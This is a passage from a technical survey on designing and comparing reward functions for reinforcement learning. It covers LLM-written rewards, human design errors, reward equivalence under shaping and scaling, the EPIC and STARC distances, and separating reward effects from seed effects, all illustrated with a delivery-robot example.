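A single score can miss differences between the winning reward functions. Field and colleagues tested the winners from three language models on a real robot hand with ten household objects. With the palm up and the object turning about one axis, the three averaged between 2.1 and 2.5 full turns. With the palm down and a different axis, they averaged 0.5, 0.6 and 1.8. The test used only one trained policy per reward, so luck in training may explain part of the gap.

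Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, treats disagreement between candidates as a fault to repair. A language model writes several versions of each reward term, such as the terms for a walking robot's speed and stability. The system then gives each term $R_i$ an uncertainty score:

$$U(R_i) = 1 - \max\big(S_{\text{text}}(R_i),\, S_{\text{semantic}}(R_i)\big)$$

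$S_{\text{text}}$ measures how similar the versions are as strings of characters, and $S_{\text{semantic}}$ measures how similar they are in meaning, according to a neural network trained on code. When a term has a high score, the language model writes alternatives and the system adopts the most consistent one. The system then tunes each term separately and combines the terms into one reward. This worked well by the usual standard, with agents succeeding on 65.6% of a set of two-handed manipulation tasks, compared with 55.3% for Eureka.

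A designer could use the same score for the opposite purpose, to find the terms that the language model interprets in different ways. But because the formula takes a maximum, either kind of similarity is enough to make the interpretations of a term look as if they agree. The code for a penalty per person, `w * people`, and the code for a single penalty per trip, `w * (people > 0)`, differ by only six characters, yet the robot never takes route B under the second. Code similarity is therefore a poor guide to which candidates to keep.

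### Getting varied readings from a language model

The simplest control is temperature, a setting that determines how readily a language model picks less likely words. If an option has probability $p_i$ at the normal setting of 1, then at temperature T it has probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the robot's reward depends on a single word choice. At a temperature of 1, the model writes a penalty per person 90% of the time, per trip 9% of the time, and per second within earshot of a desk 1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, these become 70%, 22% and 7%, and the chance that 16 samples include at least one per-second penalty rises from 15% to 71%. Near a temperature of 0, all 16 would penalize the robot per person.

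Raising the temperature makes all the other words less predictable too, so more of the code will fail. It also can't do much to surface a reading that the model almost never produces. Drawing more samples has the same limit. A reading with a 5% chance of appearing in each draw is missing from 44% of sets of 16 draws, and a designer needs 59 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Another option is to reword the task statement. Field and colleagues tried several wordings and found that the simpler ones were unclear and the more detailed ones brought in human biases. They settled on a description close to the one behind the human-written reward, so their wording didn't add variety. A designer who wants variety would use several wordings, but a rewording can change the task. "Deliver the parcel fast while minimising disturbance" turns a possible ban on disturbing people into a trade-off, even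 though it sounds like a paraphrase of the robot's instruction. The person who made the request should confirm that each rewording means the same thing. Otherwise, the sample may include reward functions for a different task.

Using several language models adds only limited variety to the sample. All five models in *Text2Touch* built their rewards from much the same parts: contact between hand and object, the object's position and orientation, and a bonus for success. Only DeepSeek-R1 combined position and orientation in a single signal, by tracking points on the object. Language models learn from much of the same published code, so similar rewards from different models are weak evidence that an interpretation of the task is the only sensible one.

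The Gran Turismo results show how narrow a sample can be. Ma and colleagues sorted the terms of 200 generated rewards into categories. All 200 rewards had terms for avoiding collisions, staying on the track and moving forward, 91% had a term for smooth driving, and 59% had one for clean overtaking. None of the ten most common categories was about giving a rival room, although good sportsmanship was part of the stated task.

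Ma and colleagues then adjusted the weights in each reward to match their best generated reward as closely as possible. The average correlation rose to nearly 1, so most of the variety had been in the weights. The rewards were probably this similar partly because of how the search worked: the 200 rewards came from all four rounds, and the later ones were revisions of earlier winners. A near-perfect correlation also did not guarantee the same behaviour. When the researchers retrained an agent on one of the adjusted rewards, it finished in better positions than before but collided more than the match would suggest.

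If a language model varies mainly the weights, a designer can vary them more easily and thoroughly by hand, and use the model to find different forms of reward. One way is to have the model list interpretations of the task before it writes code. The Gran Turismo system does something like this by having the model describe each reward in English first, but the model lists the parts of a single reward and is told to keep them few and simple. A designer could instead request every distinct meaning of "without disturbing anyone", and then one reward function for each, so that a rare interpretation gets as many candidates as a common one. The sender can also check a list of meanings much more easily than a folder of code.

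The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next draw will show a new reading by dividing the number of readings seen exactly once by the number of draws. If 11 of 16 rewards penalise the robot per person, four per trip and one for time within earshot, that chance is about 1 in 16. But the estimate applies only to what the same model would write next from the same prompt. All three readings assume that the robot disturbs people by being near them. If the sender's real worry is the lift, which shakes the meeting room whenever it moves, more draws may never reveal it. It may help to ask the model what assumption all its candidates share, and then to request a reward that drops it.

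### Rewards written by people

Other people may have different blind spots from a language model, but they also make mistakes. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train an agent for a small grid game. The agent should go without hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function in this game is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

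The participants knew what counted as success, but 53% still submitted rewards that failed to express the task. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The interviews suggest a common cause. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was in isolation, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. Although this looks sensible as a ranking of states, an agent can collect 0.3 at every step by staying at the water, and the best policy under this reward is to drink for ever.

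When colleagues write rewards that call for different behaviour, it doesn't necessarily mean that the task statement was ambiguous. The difference may come from errors like these, which arose among thirty people who all had the same goal. The person who wrote a reward can help to tell an error from a different reading of the task. Someone who sees their agent drinking for ever will say that the reward was wrong, but someone who meant the robot to take route C will stand by theirs.

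People also fit their rewards to the tools they are using. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With one participant's discarded reward, an agent using one of the algorithms accumulated about 138,000 well-fed steps over training, compared with about 1,000 with the submitted reward. Abandoned drafts are therefore worth collecting along with final versions.

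The same problem affects any filter based on trained agents, and it can be severe. Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 possible rewards for the game by how well agents learned from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

The moon-landing study shows how much people's reward functions can differ even when they see identical evidence. All 11 practitioners saw the same 15 pairs of video clips, with the same expert's choice marked in each. They tuned weights for things such as approaching the pad, staying upright, using the engines and crashing. Participants with the alignment coefficient made 44 adjustments on average and the others made 50, or roughly 500 in total, but Muslimani and colleagues trained agents only on the 11 final sets of weights. For the five people without the coefficient, the agents' average success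 rate was 20%, with an equally large standard error. That is possible only if one person's weights produced a landing on the pad nearly every time and the other four people's almost never did.

Different methods of fitting weights to the same judgements can produce very different weights. In a separate experiment, Muslimani and colleagues used 1,429 comparisons of racing laps, all of which favoured the faster lap, to learn how much to reward progress along the track. The standard method gave a weight of 0.5, and their own method gave 7.0. The standard method reacts strongly to comparisons that the reward ranks incorrectly, which kept the weight low. Across 552 cars, agents trained with the lower weight failed to finish a lap with 11 cars on average, while those trained with the higher weight failed with about one. A designer who learns weights from comparisons can therefore get more candidate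 reward functions by changing the fitting method, without collecting new judgements.

A single person can also supply several candidates. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, have the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, without worrying about whether it works in the others. They treat each one as evidence about a single true reward, with the same model of an imperfect designer as in inverse reward design. If $\tilde\theta_i$ is the reward written for environment $\tilde M_i$, then

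$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

The product assumes that, given the true reward θ, the designer writes each reward without regard to the others.

Suppose the robot's designer writes a weight of 100 for a building that has only routes A and B, and a weight of 20 for one that has only B and C. Each weight sends the robot along route B in its building. The first therefore suggests that the true weight is above 15 and the second that it is below 60, so the two are compatible. If the possible weights are 5, 20 and 100, all equally likely at the start, and β is 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

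| True weight | After the first reward only | After the second reward only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 49% | 20% |
| 20 | 41% | 49% | 77% |
| 100 | 49% | 2% | 3% |

Ratner and colleagues tested the method in two studies. In one, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps, and the other used a robot arm. The method took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments at once, and the resulting plans had 69.8% less regret in new environments. In the grid study, the researchers showed people the route to reproduce, so these figures measure how well the method recovers a known reward. The method's advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the features that mattered.

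For planning, Ratner and colleagues average over the inferred distribution, which merges the candidates into one. A designer studying the range of plausible rewards would keep the individual samples. The separate rewards are also worth re-examining when no single weight can explain them all. If a designer wants route A in one building and route C in another, even though the people and delays are the same in both, they may be responding to something the features leave out.

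### Forcing candidates to disagree

A designer can search specifically for reward functions that differ from one another, rather than hoping that a sample contains different readings of the task. The idea comes from work on prediction. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) train several models on the same data with a constraint that forces them to compute different functions. The models find useful features that ordinary training ignores.

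A version for rewards could use two sets of trips, one that the sender has judged and one that nobody has. The designer looks for two reward functions that minimise

$$\ell(R_1) + \ell(R_2) - \lambda\, D(R_1, R_2)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of errors a reward makes on the judged pairs of trips, D is the number of unjudged pairs that the two rewards put in opposite orders, and λ sets how much disagreement counts relative to errors. Suppose the sender has said only that route B is better than route A, and the unjudged pair is B and C. The search will then return one weight between 15 and 60 and another above 60, and these two weights put B and C in opposite orders.

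Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, apply a related idea to a platform game in which an agent should collect a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the evidence equally well. An agent trained in the ordinary way may run past a coin that has moved. They propose forming several reward functions that agree on the training levels, then using new levels without reward labels to find where those functions disagree. In the delivery example, the empty building corresponds to the training levels, and a weekday morning supplies the unlabelled cases.

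It is less clear whether forcing candidates to disagree produces readings a person would recognise. The coin and the end of the level are easy to name, and the game offers few other explanations for the agent's success. In a real office, a flexible reward model could fit "B is better than A" by favouring corridors with a blue carpet, and it would disagree with the other candidates on many trips. A search that rewards disagreement may even be biased towards such odd readings, because they far outnumber the sensible ones. Teney and colleagues had the same problem with images, and they constrain their models to follow patterns found in real data. This rules out differences that depend on meaningless noise, but it wouldn't rule out the carpet reading, because blue carpet is a real pattern in the office.

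Written candidates have an advantage here because they can come with an explanation. A designer could show a language model the trips that the sender has judged and ask for a reward that agrees with all of them but reverses the order of B and C. The model would also write one sentence explaining what the sender would have to care about for that reward to be right. The sender can reject "prefers blue carpets" in a few seconds, but may well hesitate over "would rather wait an extra minute than have the robot pass one person", and that second candidate should stay in the sample.

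## Removing candidates that differ only on paper

In a sample of reward functions, some formulas usually express the same reading of the task. Two rewards may look nothing alike but rank every possible policy in the same order. Such rewards are equivalent, and an ideal agent has no reason to behave differently under them. A designer who counts them separately will think the task statement is more ambiguous than it is, and will run an extra round of training for each duplicate.

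Under the delivery reward with w = 20, routes A, B and C have returns of −120, −110 and −150. Suppose a second designer doubles every number in that reward, then adds 300 points on delivery. The returns become 60, 80 and 0. The routes still rank B, A, C, and every gap between them has doubled.

The 300 points leave the robot's choice of route unchanged only because every route ends in delivery. The robot might also be allowed to decline the job, for a return of 0 under both rewards. Declining would then beat all three routes under the original reward, so the robot would stay in the post room, but under the second reward it would take route B for 80 points. The two rewards would no longer be duplicates, so a designer should list every way a run can end before removing any candidates.

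### Changes that preserve the ranking

Doubling a reward, or multiplying it by any other positive number, multiplies every policy's return by the same number, so the order stays the same. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) limits this claim to its own setting of unregularised learning. The limit matters in practice because many algorithms also reward the agent for acting unpredictably. Suppose such an algorithm picks each route with a probability proportional to $e^{0.1J}$. With w = 20, it takes A 27% of the time, B 72% and C 1%. After doubling, it takes A 12% of the time, B 88% and C almost never.

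Designers also add hints to speed up learning, such as points for getting closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a hint cannot change the best policy if it has a particular form, called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

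Over a run of T steps, the added terms are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total depends only on where the run starts and on where and when it ends. Tasks of finite length also need Φ to equal zero in every state that ends a run, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out. Then all runs from the same starting state gain the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

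Suppose the recipient's desk is 40 metres from the post room in a straight line. A designer gives the robot 3 points for each metre it gets closer and takes away 3 for each metre it moves further off. With no discounting, every route to the desk gains 120 points, even one that first leads away from it. If the designer forgets the deduction for moving away, a robot that moves at one metre a second can step back a metre and forward again for ever, each time losing 2 points for time and gaining 3. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested a bonus with this kind of fault in small grid mazes, and none of their 20 training runs learned the task.

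The 300 points on delivery would also count as shaping if the robot received them however the run ended, even if it declined the job. The potential would be −300 everywhere before the end and 0 at the end. Subtracting the robot's penalties on arrival instead of during the run is also shaping, provided the state records the penalties so far. Shaping could also explain some of the weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the experts'.

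A third kind of change is possible when an action has several possible outcomes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call it S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where S′ is the next state. Suppose a door opens on half of the robot's attempts. A reward of 10 when it opens and −10 when it sticks averages 0, so it ranks all policies the same way as a reward of 0 for both outcomes. The designer can also change the reward for an impossible step, such as passing through a wall, without any effect.

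Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. The result holds for a fixed environment and discount factor.

### The same best policy with a different ranking

Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. With w = 20, the robot prefers the routes in the order B, A, C. With w = 40, the returns for A, B and C are −180, −130 and −150, so the order is B, C, A. Both robots take route B until a cleaner closes it, and then the first takes A and the second takes C. Skalse and Abate prove that pairs like this exist in every environment except those with one state and two actions.

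Two candidates that rank the routes in the same order can still produce different behaviour when chance is involved. Weights of 16 and 29 both give the order B, A, C. Suppose a door on route B is locked half the time, and a robot that finds it locked has to switch to C with no extra penalty. With w = 16, trying B has an average return of −128, which is worse than route A's −108, so the robot takes A. With w = 29, trying B averages −134.5, which is better than A's −147, so the robot tries B.

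Each of these definitions gives a different count. Of the whole-number weights from 1 to 200, three (15, 30 and 60) produce ties between routes. The other 197 fall into groups as follows.

| Candidates count as the same if they share | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| The best route | 3 |
| The order of the three routes | 4 |
| The order of all policies, including those that choose at random | 197 |

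Only the strictest definition picks out candidates that differ purely on paper. It removes none of these weights, but it would remove a doubled or shaped copy of any of them. I would use it at this stage, because a designer who groups candidates by best route has already assumed that all three routes will stay open. Skalse and colleagues give another reason to preserve the whole ranking, since learning algorithms often settle for a policy below the best one.

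### What different kinds of evidence can tell apart

Even unlimited data of a given kind can be consistent with several candidate rewards, in which case the reward is called partially identifiable. Skalse and colleagues work out which rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish in a fixed environment.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves those actions best |
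| Choices by someone who makes costly mistakes less often, in every state | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact return of every complete run | Shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free choices between gambles over complete runs | The same as for noisy comparisons, plus positive scaling |

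Most of these sources leave only harmless ambiguity, because the undetectable changes to the reward function preserve the ranking of policies. The exception in the table is watching someone who always acts optimally. If the sender always carries parcels along route B, the designer cannot tell whether the sender would choose A or C when B is closed.

A sender's choices can reveal more about their weight if they sometimes make mistakes. A sender who always picks the better trip will choose B over A every time, whether their weight is 16 or 29. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use for noisy comparisons, people make more mistakes when two trips are close in value. With the noise set at β = 0.1, a sender with a weight of 16 picks B 55% of the time, and one with a weight of 29 picks it 94% of the time, so enough repeated answers would separate the two. This works only if people make errors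 in exactly the way the model assumes and the sender is patient enough to answer the same question many times.

The guarantees also no longer hold when the environment changes. If someone repairs the sticking door so that it always opens, the robot gets 10 points from one of the two formerly equivalent rewards and nothing from the other. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the transition probabilities of even one state can put formerly equivalent rewards as far apart as their distance measure allows. Changing the discount factor can do the same in any environment where actions matter, because shaping terms built for one discount factor don't cancel under another. A designer who merges candidates for one building therefore has to check again whether they are equivalent in the next.

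### Why correlation misleads

One shortcut is to calculate the returns of several runs under two rewards and correlate the two sets of returns. Correlation ignores positive scaling and added constants, so the w = 20 reward and its doubled copy correlate at exactly 1. A correlation below 1 is little help in predicting which route each robot will take.

| Weights | Correlation over the three routes | Best routes |
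|---|---|---|
| 14 and 16 | 0.997 | A and B |
| 5 and 20 | 0.88 | A and B |
| 20 and 100 | −0.45 | B and C |
| 16 and 59 | −0.46 | B and B |

The correlation between weights of 5 and 20 is strong mainly because route C comes far behind the other two under both. The robot's choice depends on the small gap between A and B, which has little effect on the correlation. Weights of 16 and 59 correlate negatively because route A is nearly the best under one and by far the worst under the other, but the robot wouldn't take A under either.

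Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe a further problem when runs start in different places. Shaping then adds a different constant to runs from each starting point. With large enough constants, a designer can push the correlation between any two rewards close to 1 or −1 without changing what either robot does. Comparing the rewards number by number is even worse, because doubling a reward moves it far from the original, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together.

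### Distances that ignore duplicates

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid these problems. It compares single-step rewards in three stages.

The first stage removes shaping, by replacing each reward with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the first term, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes any added constant. To normalise the two standard versions, the second stage subtracts each one's average over a chosen collection of steps and divides by its spread, which removes scaling.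 The third stage calculates their correlation ρ and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposites.

In a three-by-three grid, Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of 0 between a reward given only at the goal and one that also rewards progress. The distance was 0.27 between two other rewards, one of which had a steep penalty for falling off a cliff, although they shared a best policy when the agent always moved as intended. On a slippery grid, their best policies differ, and the one under the cliff penalty keeps further from the edge.

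EPIC also limits regret. If an agent follows the best policy for $R_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward, its regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

K is at least 1 and grows when the chosen steps cover the agents' actual behaviour poorly, and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the reward values. The limit is loose, because with γ = 0.99 it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$.

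*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues that a loss should be judged against the gap between the best and worst policies, not the size of the reward's numbers. A loss of 10 points is serious if that gap is only 11 points, however large the numbers are. The paper proves that EPIC does not provide a limit on the loss relative to this gap.

For example, suppose one reward for the delivery robot ranks the routes A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and both include the same penalty of a million points for passing through a wall. The robot can't pass through walls, so the penalty doesn't change any return. But if the steps used for the comparison include impossible ones, the shared penalty dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance is close to 0. A larger penalty brings the distance even closer to 0, but an agent trained on the wrong reward still loses the full difference between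 the best and worst returns, so no fixed multiple of the distance can bound that loss. EPIC can also err in the other direction, by giving a distance above 0 to two rewards that differ only in the wall penalty and therefore rank all policies alike.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that corrects both faults. Its first stage removes redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy π, calculate the average return $V^\pi(s)$ it earns from each state, and replace the reward with

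$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The average is over the next states that can actually follow, so a penalty for walking through walls drops out. The next stage divides the result by its overall size, and the last measures the distance d between the two results. Skalse and colleagues prove that d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also prove that the worst-case loss, as a share of the range from best to worst, lies between two fixed multiples of d:

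$$L\,d(R_1,R_2) \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; U\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

The loss here is the largest drop in return under $R_1$ that an agent can incur by switching to a policy whose return under $R_2$ is at least as high. L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment but not on the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and that of a comparable STARC distance was 0.856, a smaller improvement than the theory might suggest. The STARC distance needs the return of a policy from every state, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that this takes much more computation than EPIC's sampling.

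Estimates of STARC distances can be poor in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it at about 0.9, on a scale that runs to 2, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for a reward with a second target was 1.26. The estimates correctly ranked the shaped copy as closer, but a designer looking for distances near zero would have missed the duplicate. In a simpler task, Gleave and colleagues' estimates of EPIC distances between equivalent rewards were below 0.001.

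EPIC doesn't account for which steps are possible in the environment, which can be an advantage when the robot may move to another building where previously impossible steps may be possible. STARC is the better choice for one known building. With either method, the estimate reflects only the steps used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matched the true one except near a decoy far from the goal. With steps from an agent moving at random, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017. Adding steps from an expert that often got past the wall between the start and the decoy raised the distance to 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

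### Grouping the candidates

For a small task like the delivery, a designer can find duplicates without either distance:

1. Fix the environment, the discount factor and the list of ways a run can end.
2. Choose varied policies that start from the same place, including some that fail or give up, and calculate each one's average return under every candidate.
3. For each pair of candidates, check whether $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ fits all the policies exactly, with a above zero. If it does, put them in the same group.
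4. Try some new policies on each group, and split any group whose members no longer fit.

Returns under the w = 20 reward and its copy fit a line with a = 2 and b = 300. Declining the job does not fit this line, because it returns 0 under both rewards. The check needs at least three policies with different returns, because a line fits any two points. It also needs people in the building, because every weight gives the same returns at night. Rewards that only nearly fit a line should stay separate, since even weights of 14 and 16 lead to different routes.

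For rewards that have complicated code or were learned by neural networks, the designer needs to use EPIC or STARC instead, and then has to decide how small a distance counts as zero. One way to decide is to make known duplicates by shaping and rescaling a candidate at random, then estimate the distances between them.

Equivalent rewards can still produce different agents, because training rarely finds the best policy and some rewards are easier to learn from. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava that had one gap. They compared a reward for reaching the goal with two shaped versions, one based on the shortest path and the other on straight-line distance. All three rank policies in practically the same order. Agents learned faster with the shortest-path version than with the other two, although one of these comparisons only just reached statistical significance.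 The straight-line version gave no clear benefit and more than doubled deaths in lava early in training.

The deaths are partly explained by a rule that keeps shaping harmless over a whole run: the potential has to be zero wherever the run ends, including in the lava. An agent halfway to the goal therefore earned about 0.5 points from the straight-line hint for stepping into lava, but about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Shaping adds the same total to a run that ends in lava as to one that reaches the goal, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the immediate reward. Even with the shortest-path version, on a map with a wall in place of the lava, some agents with a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned.

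Differences in training also complicate comparisons between rewards that aren't equivalent. In one example from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm. All eight passed an initial check, but the trained agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The 0% agent's failure to press the button doesn't mean its reward was intended to make it leave the button alone.

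For this reason, a designer shouldn't throw away the duplicates. Training agents on two or three rewards from the same group shows how much behaviour varies when the ranking of policies is the same. If agents from different groups differ no more than that, the designer has little evidence that the difference comes from the interpretation of the task that each reward encodes.

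## Measuring how far the trained behaviours diverge

Two agents trained on different rewards may behave differently because of the rewards or only because of their random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the network's starting weights and the actions the agent happens to try early in training. If a designer trains one robot with a reward weight of 5 and another with 20, and they take different routes, the designer can't yet tell whether the reward or the seed explains the difference. The comparison needs several agents for each candidate reward, trained with different seeds.

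### Training and testing the agents

1. Choose the test situations before training anything, so that the results can't influence the choice.
2. Train an agent on every candidate with each of the same three to five seeds, and give all the agents the same amount of training.
3. Check that each agent learned its own reward. It should beat an agent that acts at random, and no agent from another candidate should do clearly better on that reward.
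4. Run every agent in every test situation with the same chance events. If a door sticks for one robot, it should stick for all of them.
5. Record what each agent did, which states it visited and what return it earned under every candidate, including those it never trained on.
6. Compare the differences between agents that had different rewards with the differences between agents that had the same one.

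The check in step 3 comes from *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026). Its system evolves large numbers of rewards for simulated environments with no set task. It keeps a reward only if the agent trained on it scores highest on that reward and beats random behaviour. An agent can lose on its own reward because training stops before it finds the best policy. A designer who sees this should train for longer before drawing conclusions from the agent's behaviour.

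Changing only the random seed can produce many different behaviours. Besides the 82 taxi networks that behaved identically, Gross and colleagues trained 18 others on the same data with different seeds, and these fell into nine further behavioural groups.

The main drawback is training time. Five candidates with five seeds each require 25 training runs, which would take 250 days of machine time at ten days a run, as in Gran Turismo. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids trained policies for this reason and uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare how two rewards rank a varied collection of runs. It argues that this covers all the runs, not only the top-ranked ones. But training pushes an agent toward the top-ranked run, and two rewards can rank nearly every pair of runs the same way yet differ on which run is best. Ranking runs is a quick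 way to choose which candidates to train, but it doesn't replace the training.

### Splitting the variance between reward and seed

Let $Y_{ij}$ be some measurement of the agent that had reward i and seed j, such as the number of people it passed. The two-way decomposition treats each measurement as a sum:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of the reward, $b_j$ is the effect that a seed has on all rewards alike, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If these effects are independent, their variances add up:

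$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{\text{reward}} + \sigma^2_{\text{seed}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$$

To estimate the three parts from m rewards and n seeds, the designer calculates the average for each reward, $\bar Y_{i\cdot}$, the average for each seed, $\bar Y_{\cdot j}$, and the overall average, $\bar Y$. Three quantities called mean squares measure the spread:

$$MS_{\text{reward}} = \frac{n}{m-1}\sum_i (\bar Y_{i\cdot}-\bar Y)^2, \qquad MS_{\text{seed}} = \frac{m}{n-1}\sum_j (\bar Y_{\cdot j}-\bar Y)^2$$

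$$MS_{\text{rest}} = \frac{1}{(m-1)(n-1)}\sum_{i,j} (Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{i\cdot}-\bar Y_{\cdot j}+\bar Y)^2$$

The estimates are then

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{reward}} = \frac{MS_{\text{reward}}-MS_{\text{rest}}}{n}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{seed}} = \frac{MS_{\text{seed}}-MS_{\text{rest}}}{m}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{rest}} = MS_{\text{rest}}$$

The subtraction is needed because the averages for different rewards would differ slightly by chance even if the rewards had no effect. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero.

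Suppose the designer trains the delivery robot with three weights and three seeds, then counts the people each robot passes on a morning when all three routes are open. One robot with a weight of 20 hasn't learned properly and takes route A instead of B.

| Weight | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean squares are 6.78 for the reward, 0.44 for the seed and 0.44 for the rest. The estimated variances are therefore 2.11, 0 and 0.44, so the reward accounts for 83% of the total variance and the rest for 17%.

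The seed's share is zero even though seed 3 caused the trouble, because the seed term covers only effects that a seed has on every reward alike, and seed 3 disrupted just one. With only one agent for each combination of reward and seed, that kind of disruption is counted in the remainder. To see how much luck in training matters overall, a designer can add the seed's share to the remainder, which gives 17% here.

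The decomposition works only on numbers, so for routes the designer can compare pairs of robots instead. In the table, robots with the same weight take different routes in 2 of 9 pairs (22%), and robots with different weights do so in 24 of 27 pairs (89%). If the two percentages were close, the designer would have little reason to attribute the different routes to the rewards.

### Five generated rewards crossed with five seeds

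Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, applied this decomposition to rewards written by the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. In one task, DoorKey-8×8, an agent on a small grid has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The built-in reward comes only at the end, and agents that relied on it alone succeeded 2.3% of the time. The model's code added rewards for progress along the way.

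The researchers trained ten agents, each with a new reward and a new seed. Average success rose to 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 percentage points. A spread that wide is possible only if most agents ended up close to 0% or 100%.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained ten agents on one fixed reward and got a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. When they instead fixed the seed and trained on ten different rewards, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. The result of this kind of comparison depends heavily on which reward and which seed are held fixed. On some simulated robots, the seed appeared to account for more than 100% of the variance. Wang and colleagues therefore trained all 25 combinations of five rewards and five seeds on each of four tasks. The brackets give 95% intervals.

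| Task | Share due to reward | Share due to seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor, a search along a corridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

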